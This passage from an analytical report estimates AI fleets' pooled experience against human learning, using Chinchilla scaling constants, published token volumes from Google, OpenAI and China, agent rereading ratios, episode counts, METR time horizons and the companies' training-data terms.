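The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each corresponds to one parameter, which is a very loose assumption, the brain is about 15 times the size of a 10-trillion-parameter model. Larger models need less data to reach the same level, so perhaps people need little data because their brains are big.

Hoffmann and colleagues provide a formula for testing this. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and described the final error, or loss, as

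***L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>**

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the extra error from a finite number of parameters, and the last term is the extra error from finite data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

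Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so for a fixed budget a company can have more parameters only by using fewer tokens. The compute-optimal point is the split with the lowest loss. Suppose a company at this point adds 1% to *N* and takes 1% off *D*. The parameter term falls by about α% of itself and the data term rises by about β% of itself. These changes must cancel, since otherwise shifting the split would lower the loss. Therefore

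α × (parameter term) = β × (data term),

and the parameter term is β/α times the data term.

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, and the company can cut its data until the data term has grown to replace it. The data term can then be 1 + β/α times as large as before. Because it equals *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>, the company can divide its data by

**(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>**

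*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) checked the constants by reading 240 of the original results off a published chart. It found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding in their paper made the fit worse.

| Constants | α | β | Reduction in data with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
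| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |

The lower figure has better support. Hoffmann and colleagues published constants that imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, but they trained Chinchilla with 20, as their other two methods recommended. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants agree with 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data.

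Patel's version of this result, a reduction by a factor of about 10, is therefore slightly too high. He adds that different constants would not change the nature of the result, which is true for any values close to the measured ones but not for all values. If α and β were both 0.1, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 1,000. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that the usual search for the constants covers ranges that researchers chose by rule of thumb. Still, moving β up or down by its standard error of 0.02 changes Besiroglu and colleagues' factor of 7.1 only to between 6.9 and 7.4.

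With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger, the size the brain would be, cuts the data it needs by a factor of about 4. An infinitely large model would need even less data. For a compute-optimal model, size alone therefore explains very little of a gap that is a factor of 50,000 or more.

However, most current models are not compute-optimal. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter. By the same formula, a model with unlimited parameters could match it with about 460 billion tokens, 33 times fewer. Some of the apparent gap therefore reflects a business decision, but 460 billion tokens would still be 2,300 times what a person gets. This calculation also applies the formula well beyond the 500 billion tokens on which Hoffmann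 and colleagues based it.

The formula is also least reliable where there are many parameters and little data. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five such training runs, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar budgets. Kim and colleagues studied this situation by limiting models to 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person. With standard training, increasing model size eventually made results worse, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million parameters because it memorized its data instead of learning general patterns.

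Kim and colleagues corrected this with weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training and worked best at about 30 times the usual value. They also trained several models separately and combined their predictions. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match what both methods together would achieve with unlimited computing. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit falls quickly. None of these savings is close to a thousandfold, and multiplying them would overstate the total because they overlap.

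Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The formula and the experiments support him for ordinary pretraining. But both concern the data needed to reach a given loss in predicting text, and people never reach that loss. Even language models from 2022 were better than people at guessing the next token. The formula can show how much data a bigger model would save, but not how much a person would need to match one.

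Byrnes rejects the idea that the brain is an enormous language model, though he grants that it is coherent. His main reason is that brains differ from language models in many other ways, including how they keep learning and how their circuits are arranged.

### The gap for one further skill

The fleets in the pooling argument run models that have already finished pretraining, so the relevant comparison is how much more experience a trained model needs than an educated person to learn one additional skill. The 100,000-fold difference between a pretraining corpus and a childhood's experience doesn't measure this, because the model also used the corpus to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages that the person never learned.

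Patel thinks the gap is also large for a single skill. He writes that a pretrained model needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated person doesn't. Data companies hire hundreds of experts for each skill to write sample answers and scoring guides. In reinforcement learning, a model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task that a student would practice once or twice. If the model and the student did the same number of tasks, the repeated attempts alone would put *k* in the hundreds or thousands. Patel believes the model also needs many more tasks.

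Within a session, a model can need little or no more experience than a person to learn something new. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar software library correctly after reading its documentation once. Amodei thinks this kind of learning, combined with broad training, may be enough for AI that matches a "country of geniuses", even if models never learn on the job as people do. He says a million tokens of context can amount to days of human learning. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens would amount to 375 hours, or 23 waking days.

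Patel asked Amodei why companies build so many training environments for particular programs if models already learn this well from context. Amodei answered that the aim is to train on enough skills that the model generalizes, rather than to cover each one, as happened when language models moved from narrow collections of text to the whole web. If he is right, *k* for the next skill should fall as training broadens. He gives no measurement of how far it has fallen, and what companies still spend on expert data suggests it remains high for many kinds of work.

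The training method can also change *k* a great deal. When Kim and colleagues gave pretrained models further training on mathematical text, their combined models did better with 4 billion tokens than the standard method did with 73 billion. They put the improvement at 17.5 times, although the abstract of the conference version, *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (2026), omits this figure. This compares two training methods, so it doesn't give a value for *k*.

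For pooling, the difference between these values of *k* is decisive. In the earlier example of 10,000 copies and a 1,000-hour skill, the fleet ties with the person when the usable share *u* equals *k*/42,000:

| *k* | Share of the fleet's hours that must be usable for a tie |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 119%, which is impossible |
| 500,000 | 1,190%, which is impossible |

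At a *k* of 100, the fleet would keep up with the person even if only one hour in 420 were useful for training. If *k* were as large as the ratio between corpora and childhoods, 10,000 copies could not keep up even if every hour were useful. Keeping up would then take about 12,000 copies at a *k* of 50,000 and 119,000 at a *k* of 500,000, all doing the same kind of work.

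## How many tokens fleets process, and how many of them are new

Companies rarely say how many copies of a model they run or how many do the same kind of work. They publish token counts instead, mostly in speeches and on calls with investors. These counts are very large, but they cover processed tokens, so much of the total may be text that the models processed more than once.

### Totals from Google, OpenAI and China

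Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that the company's products together processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) in May 2026. The total grew about 50-fold in the first year and nearly sevenfold in the second. The May 2026 figure is about 107 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than a pretraining corpus of 100 trillion.

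Google's APIs, which let other companies' software call its models, handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May 2026, or 820 trillion in a 30-day month. That is a quarter of the total, so most of the volume seems to come from Google's own products. Google's internal coding tools used more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March.

OpenAI publishes a rate for its APIs, which apparently leaves out ChatGPT and its more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute at its developer conference, and OpenAI (2026) reported more than 15 billion in a funding announcement on March 31. Google's API rate was similar at both times:

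| Date | Google's APIs, tokens a minute | OpenAI's APIs, tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 6 billion |
| March–April 2026 | 16 billion | 15 billion |
| May 2026 | 19 billion | |
| July 2026 | 22 billion | |
| Third-quarter results, 2026 | 32 billion | |

Google's figures show that its API traffic has more than quadrupled in about a year. The first figure comes from Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025), those for April and July from Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), and the latest from AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter*.

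China's government publishes a national total of token use. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) reports that daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion by the end of the year, and passed 140 trillion in March 2026. TechNode (2026) reported that officials were still citing the March figure in July.

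The table converts the totals into upbringings of 200 million tokens and into corpora of 10 to 100 trillion, using 30-day months.

| Source | Tokens a month | Human upbringings | Pretraining corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion | 16 million | 32 to 320 |
| China, March 2026 | 4.2 quadrillion | 21 million | 42 to 420 |
| Google's APIs, third-quarter results | 1.4 quadrillion | 6.9 million | 14 to 138 |
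| OpenAI's APIs, March 2026 | 650 trillion | 3.2 million | 6.5 to 65 |

At the May rate, Google's systems take about a sixth of a second to process as many tokens as a person takes in while growing up. The fleets have processed far more tokens than any training run has used, but this is not a fair measure of their experience, because all these totals cover many different models and much of what they count is not experience in any useful sense.

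### Reasoning and automatic features

In October 2025, when Google's total was 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that the number mostly measured computing effort. The article attributed this mainly to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. It cited an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. The total probably also includes images, audio and video, which models process as tokens too, but Google gives no breakdown.

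Counting reasoning tokens overstates pooled experience. A request that takes 17 times as many tokens is still one request, and the user asks for the same thing and has the same chance to react to the answer. The extra tokens are new, because the model has just written them, but they contain no new information from outside the model.

Reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the later growth, however, because people were also using the Gemini app much more. Pichai says the app's daily requests grew more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, about as much as Google's token total. The app is only one product, and Google doesn't publish the number of requests across all its products.

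Many other tokens come from features that run without anyone choosing to use a model. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, have more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Suppose each user saw one summary a day and the model processed 10,000 tokens of web pages and other text to produce it. The feature would then use 750 trillion tokens a month, nearly a quarter of Google's total. The usage rate and tokens per summary are invented, but they illustrate how a few typed words can lead to thousands of processed tokens.

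### Rereading in agent sessions

Long agent sessions also inflate the totals, because the model rereads the session so far at every step. TechNode links the rise in China's token use to agents, since one user instruction can trigger several model calls.

Consider a session of 50 steps in which each step adds 2,000 tokens, partly written by the model and partly returned by tools. The model handles 2,000 tokens in the first step, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the last. Together this makes

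2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 1,275 = 2.55 million processed tokens.

The session contains only 100,000 new tokens, so the model processed 25.5 tokens for every new one. For *n* steps that each add *s* tokens, the processed total is *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and the new total is *sn*. Dividing the first by the second gives

**processed tokens per new token = (*n* + 1)/2**

The ratio is 1 for a single step, 5.5 for 10 steps and 100.5 for 200. It doesn't depend on *s*, as long as every step adds the same amount.

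Longer sessions can therefore make experience appear to grow faster than it does. If the agent works for 100 steps instead of 50, it collects twice as many new tokens but processes almost four times as many in total (10.1 million). Companies increasingly use agents for long tasks, so this effect could account for some of the growth in providers' totals.

Real sessions also begin with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, which the model rereads at every step. If these take up 20,000 tokens, the 50-step session processes another million tokens, for a total of 3.55 million. Only 120,000 of those are new, so the ratio of processed to new tokens becomes about 30. Software can limit this ratio by dropping or summarizing old parts of a session. If it keeps the context below 200,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the ratio stays below 100 however long the agent works.

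Rereading costs less than reading something for the first time, because the provider can store the results of calculations it has already done on the text. This is called caching. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*, a price tracker, lists GPT-5.5 in August 2026 at $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Suppose the model writes 400 of the 2,000 tokens in each step and tools supply the other 1,600. The whole session then costs:

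| Part of the 50-step session | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results, read for the first time | 80,000 | $0.40 |
| Text the model writes | 20,000 | $0.60 |
| Earlier text, reread from the cache | 2.45 million | $1.23 |
| Total | 2.55 million | $2.23 |

Without the discount, rereading would cost $12.25. Caching makes long sessions affordable, but rereading text still adds no new experience. Tokens are also a billing unit. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, calls them "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand", according to Fortune (2026). For billing, it makes sense to count a token every time a model processes it.

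### The heaviest users

Rereading also helps explain how one person can use billions of tokens a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's heaviest internal user goes through about 100 billion a month and that someone outside the company uses even more, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user*. One hundred billion tokens is as many as 500 people take in while growing up. If the internal user ran only 50-step sessions like the one above, that would be about 1,300 sessions a day and 3.9 billion new tokens a month, or about 20 upbringings' worth.

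Alan D. Thompson (2026), who compiles estimates of AI output, lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, six times Altman's figure. The two figures could differ because they cover different months or count tokens differently. Thompson also lists 60.2 trillion Claude tokens used by Meta's staff over a similar period.

Spending figures suggest a similar scale. OpenAI's researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000, according to *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (Kelly, 2026). At the prices above, $600 buys about 270 of the 50-step sessions and $7,000 buys about 3,100. These numbers are only a rough guide because the researchers may use different models and work differently.

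By July 2026, nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens within a year, and over 2,000 had each processed more than 100 billion. A trillion tokens equals 5,000 upbringings, but a company could reach that total by running the same few kinds of agent session over and over.

The average person uses far less than any of these, although the average is uncertain. Altman put it at about 100,000 tokens a month, according to The American Bazaar, which would come to 830 trillion a month for 8.3 billion people. Google alone reports nearly four times as many, so Altman's estimate is either too low or based on a narrower count.

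### Measured input and output

The share of tokens that are output sets a minimum for the share that are new, because everything a model writes is new when it appears. Input can be either new or reread.

The best public measurements come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes records of more than 100 trillion tokens, covering the length and type of each request but not its text. Over roughly the period of the study, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, and the average response, including reasoning, grew from about 150 to 400. Output made up about 6% of the tokens in a typical request by late 2025, down from 9%.

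Programming caused most of the growth in prompt length. Programming requests often contained more than 20,000 input tokens, and their share of all tokens rose from about 11% in early 2025 to more than half. This is consistent with agents rereading code and earlier steps. But the study doesn't link requests from the same session, so its averages can't show how much of each prompt was new. OpenRouter's users may also differ from those of Google Search or ChatGPT.

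The 50-step example is more extreme than the average OpenRouter request. Its steps average 51,000 tokens, about eight times the OpenRouter average, and the model writes less than 1% of the tokens it processes. The example represents long coding sessions better than it represents a whole fleet.

Thompson assumes a much higher output share. When a company reports only a total, he counts 75% of it as input and 25% as output, which he considers typical of chat. For Google, he infers 77% input and 23% output, and attributes this split to summaries of search results, emails and documents. The inference is weak because it combines Google's total with an estimate of how many tokens OpenAI generated. His explanation is still plausible, since a summary is much shorter than its source.

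Thompson uses this assumption in a forecast that AI models would write more each day than all of humanity by June 2026. He estimates that each person speaks and writes 16,000 words a day, or about 176 trillion tokens across humanity. Google's products, OpenAI's APIs and China's models together processed about 270 trillion tokens a day in spring 2026. If a quarter of those tokens were output, the output was about 67 trillion, less than two-fifths of the human total. At OpenRouter's output share of 6%, it was only about 17 trillion. These published totals fall well short of the forecast, but they don't disprove it because they leave out ChatGPT and several large companies.

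### A range for new tokens

The providers don't break their totals down into new and reread text, so a rough range for Google has to rely on the output shares above and assumptions about the input.

People's own typing is the smallest part. If each of the Gemini app's 900 million monthly users wrote 100 words a day to it, they would produce 3.6 trillion tokens a month, about 0.1% of Google's total. Even at 1,000 words a day, far more than most people are likely to write to a chatbot, the figure would be 36 trillion, or about 1%. Search queries would add little, because they are short. Pasted or uploaded documents can be long, but users often didn't write them, so the estimate counts them with text from tools.

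The lower estimate below uses OpenRouter's 6% share for output and assumes that tools and documents supply as much new text as the model writes, which is one input token in 15. The higher estimate uses Thompson's 25% for output and assumes that one input token in three is new. The first column shows the result if all of Google's traffic resembled the 50-step coding session.

| New tokens a month at Google, in trillions | All long agent sessions | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
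|---|---|---|---|
| Written by users | 4 | 4 | 36 |
| From tools and documents | 96 | 200 | 800 |
| Written by the model | 25 | 200 | 800 |
| Total | 125 | about 400 | about 1,600 |
| Share of 3,200 trillion processed | 4% | 13% | 51% |
| Human upbringings | 630,000 | 2 million | 8 million |

A plausible range for Google is therefore 400 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion new tokens a month, or between one in eight and one in two of the tokens it processes. The range depends mostly on the assumptions about input, and the true figure could lie outside it. The new share could be higher if most of Google's traffic is one-step summaries, because a web page counts as new the first time a model reads it in each session, and a popular page could be counted millions of times.

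Even the 125 trillion in the first column is larger than a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, so rereading alone doesn't refute the argument from volume. A bigger problem is that, in the lower estimate, the model wrote half of the new text, and how much a model can learn from its own writing is a separate question. Tool results can give the model new information, such as whether a program passed its tests.

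Users' own words total 4 to 36 trillion tokens a month, or 18,000 to 180,000 upbringings. Only some of this text is corrections, such as the programmer's remark that a discount must come off before tax. The rest includes questions, instructions and small talk.

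## Agent runs and task episodes compared with working careers

Token counts don't measure how many tasks a fleet has attempted. The 50-step coding session described earlier processed 2.55 million tokens, but an agent that fixed the same bug in 10 steps of the same size would have processed only 110,000. Either way, the programmer gets one fix to accept or reject. Counting episodes treats the two sessions as equal amounts of experience. It is also closer to how people describe human experience, as when they call a surgeon experienced because she has performed 2,000 operations.

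### Clock hours, human hours and tasks

Episodes range from rewording an email to a week of research, so a simple count can mislead too. There are three ways to compare a fleet's work with a career:

- **Clock hours** are the time agents spend running, added up over all copies.
- **Human-equivalent hours** are the time a competent person would need for the same tasks.
- **Tasks attempted** is the number of episodes, whatever their length.

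In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they ran for over 800 hours in total, cost roughly $18,000 and closed 97% of the performance gap in the task. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week.

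The agents logged about a hundredth of the clock hours in an 80,000-hour career. They attempted one task, or nine if each agent's share counts separately. Their human-equivalent hours are unknown. The two researchers reached 23% after about 80 hours of combined work, assuming a normal working week, but the comparison doesn't show how long they would have needed to reach 97%.

Counting episodes is harder when agents start other agents. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, ran into this problem when analyzing coding agent logs for *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), because instructions written by a model can look just like messages typed by a person. A spot check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious mistakes in telling the two apart. If a company counted every helper agent's run as an episode, one request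 could produce dozens of them.

### Requests from users

OpenAI's products have more than one billion weekly users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. If each user makes one request a week, that is at least a billion episodes a week. Someone who completes 10 tasks a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years completes 100,000 in a career. On these assumptions, OpenAI's users supply at least 10,000 careers' worth of tasks every week, though many requests may be far too small for an employee to call them tasks.

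### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the number stayed constant, the agents would log

30,000 × 8,760 = 263 million clock hours a year.

At 80,000 hours per career, the total equals about 3,300 careers. It also equals a year's work by about 131,000 full-time employees at 2,000 hours each. The total covers one platform inside one company and excludes all of Anthropic's customers.

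OpenAI reported a similar measure per researcher: in October 2026, each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). At that rate of 45.6 hours a day, they would log as many hours as a working career in less than five years. The total adds up the hours of agents running at the same time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that an earlier OpenAI figure, 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, also included helper agents that other agents started.

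An agent may get more or less done in an hour of clock time than a person does in an hour of work. It reads and writes much faster, but it may spend hours waiting for a program to finish or pursuing an approach that an expert would drop after a minute. Several agents may also search separately for the same answer. In the April experiment, the agents used about ten times as many hours as the two researchers but made much more progress.

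Soni also reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that Anthropic's monitoring checked more than a billion agent decisions in August, which gives a rough idea of the agents' pace. If these decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, which ran for 22 million hours that month, each agent averaged at least 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. At that pace, a 50-step coding session takes a little over an hour. This is slow for a program that can write a paragraph in seconds, and the remaining time may go into long outputs, tool calls and waiting.

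The results in the table depend heavily on the value of an agent-hour. The last column applies the earlier formula for pooled experience to a 1,000-hour skill. It assumes that the sample-efficiency gap *k* is 1,000, that 1% of records are usable, and that all 30,000 agents practice that one skill. A person would take 175 days to learn it.

| Human work done in one agent-hour | Careers a year | Days for the fleet to match a person |
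|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 330 | 1,389 |
| 1 hour | 3,300 | 139 |
| 10 hours | 33,000 | 14 |

But research and engineering involve many skills. If the agents divided their time evenly among 100 unrelated skills, each wait would be 100 times longer, and the wait in the middle row would be 38 years.

### How long people would need

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated human-equivalent hours for a sample of 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. The researchers gave Claude each transcript and asked how many hours a competent professional would need for the same work, assuming they already had the necessary skills, background information and tools. The average was 1.4 hours. Management tasks averaged 2.0 hours and legal tasks 1.8, while food preparation, maintenance and transportation tasks averaged 0.3 to 0.5.

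At 1.4 hours of human work each, about 57,000 conversations equal a career, and the sample equals 1.75 careers. If each of OpenAI's billion users had one such conversation a week, the total would be 17,500 careers a week. If the average request would take a person only 10 minutes, the total would be about 2,100 careers a week.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of task time in two ways. It first reworded the question and ran both versions on 1,800 conversations. The answers had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, which shows that Claude is consistent but not that it is accurate. The second, stronger test used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description. The rank correlation between its estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. The developers' own estimates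 scored 0.50, even though they knew the code. Giving Claude ten solved examples lowered its score to 0.39.

Claude overestimated the length of short tasks and underestimated that of long ones, and its estimates were too high overall. The average of 1.4 hours could therefore be too high, and task lengths probably vary more than Claude's estimates do. The test covered only software, so the errors for legal or teaching work are unknown.

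Anthropic's use of the median for each type of task may push the total in the other direction, because a median largely ignores rare long conversations. If nine conversations each represent half an hour of work and the tenth represents 20 hours, the median is half an hour but the mean is 2.45 hours. Multiplying the number of conversations by the median would miss about four-fifths of the work.

Sessions are much shorter than the human work they replace. Claude estimated that its help cut the time for a task by about 80%, which would reduce 1.4 hours to 17 minutes. In the most extreme cases, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum-planning tasks that Claude estimated would take a professional 4.5 hours. These figures omit any time users later spent checking or correcting the results, and they include work that Claude attempted but did badly. Anthropic later put Claude's success rate at 66% for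 tasks that require a college degree. If that rate applied to every conversation, the average conversation would contain about 0.9 hours of successful work.

### Most episodes are short

No occupation's average in Anthropic's sample exceeds two hours. Agents run for longer than chats, but in early 2026 even their longest uninterrupted stretches were short. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study, found that in the longest-running Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were gradually letting agents run longer and that the models could already have done more on their own. An agent may stop to ask a question, so one task can include several such stretches.

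Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that many internal records are shorter still. Mint reports that a system that reviews agents' work afterwards flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that it flags one or two cases in every 1,000. If both figures count transcripts, the system reviews 50 to 100 million a week. The 30,000 agents log about 5 million hours a week, so each transcript would average only three to six minutes and contain two to five decisions. That is too little for most engineering tasks, so either a transcript usually covers only part of a task or the system also reviews agents on other platforms. In both cases, the number of transcripts is a poor measure of the number of finished jobs.

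Episode length matters because the same total hours can contain very different experience. METR's original paper on task length, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), counts a working month as 167 hours, which gives the fourth row below.

| Length of each episode | Number of episodes in 80,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 960,000 |
| 1.4 hours | 57,000 |
| 8 hours | 10,000 |
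| 1 month (167 hours) | 479 |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 40 |

Someone who spends a career on month-long projects can complete 479 of them. The 57,000 conversations contain as many hours of work as that career, but none contains a whole month-long project. They may include many small parts of such projects, such as a paragraph of a report or one function in a program, without showing how the parts fitted together or whether the early decisions were right.

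Rare long episodes can still make up much of a fleet's total human-equivalent hours. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 episodes, 900 would take a person 5 minutes, 99 would take two hours and one would take a month of full-time work. The month-long project is 0.1% of the episodes but 38% of the hours. A company could therefore report many human-equivalent hours spent on long projects while having few examples of any one kind of project.

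Pooled experience therefore includes plenty of practice on short tasks but little on skills that only appear over months, such as planning a product or deciding when to abandon a line of research. Long projects are also harder to reassemble from logs, because they involve many sessions and people and often continue outside the software. Even for short tasks, the record of an episode may not show how the attempt turned out.

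### How long a task models can complete

A model can attempt a task of any length, so there will be records of long attempts even at tasks that models usually fail. Their success rate affects how much work people give them and how many long attempts are completed.

METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, writing code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, takes them about eight hours. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 had one of around three hours.

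Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. These are hours of human work, and the model may have run for much less time, so the figure is a poor guide to how many clock hours an agent logs.

The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In its original paper, METR found that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the field and on who supplies the reference times. METR may also skip some releases because its capacity is limited, according to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

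Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If human-equivalent hours are added up across a fleet, a 30-minute task counts ten times as much as a 3-minute one, even though the two may be about equally hard for the model.

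METR's latest update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on work related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on some capabilities remains exponential, but that models are weaker where success depends on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on coding tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can complete a research project of the same length.

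Success on real work falls off at shorter lengths than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026 edition) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The type of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run the models.

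Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. On real tasks, he puts this length at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work. His 16 minutes is compatible with OpenAI's two to four hours, because agents succeed slightly less than half the time on tasks of that longer length.

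OpenAI also cautions that some of its improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, Infobae reports. That choice also affects which tasks appear in the fleet's logs. If people mostly delegate work they expect an agent to finish, the logs will contain few long projects until models are already fairly good at them.

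## Which records can be used, and how good they are

The formula for pooled experience counts only the usable share *u* of a fleet's hours. Some records are unusable because the company has no permission to train on them. Others contain little that the model couldn't have written by itself, or come from exchanges too poor to learn from.

### What the companies' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on some consumer chats but don't train on paying business customers' sessions by default. The table gives their terms as of late 2026, except for Google's API terms, which date from 2024.

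| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it | Trains on chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Consumer chats left out | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |
| Business accounts | No training by default | No training by default | No training outside the customer's organization without permission |
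| API | No training by default | No training by default | No training on paid use, but possible training on unpaid use |
| How long consumer records last | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat, with exceptions | Up to five years if the user allows training | 18 months by default, or three years if a person reviewed the chat |

OpenAI's training rules come from its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and the 30-day limit comes from Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use consumer chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) instead describes the setting as a choice, and Engadget notes that users had to accept or decline by a deadline. None of the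 companies' terms give the number of people who refuse.

Refusing can also exclude older records from future training. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, once a person turns the setting off, the company stops using their earlier chats in new training runs, but it doesn't remove them from runs already in progress or models already trained.

Google's consumer records can be more complete than Anthropic's. Anthropic excludes the raw content that its models pull from connected services, while Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* covers data from connected apps and screenshots that Gemini takes while operating other apps on a phone. Suppose someone asks an assistant to compare two insurance contracts stored online. Anthropic's training record would contain the question and the comparison but not the contracts, so nobody could use it to check whether the comparison was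 right. Google's record could include the contracts as well.

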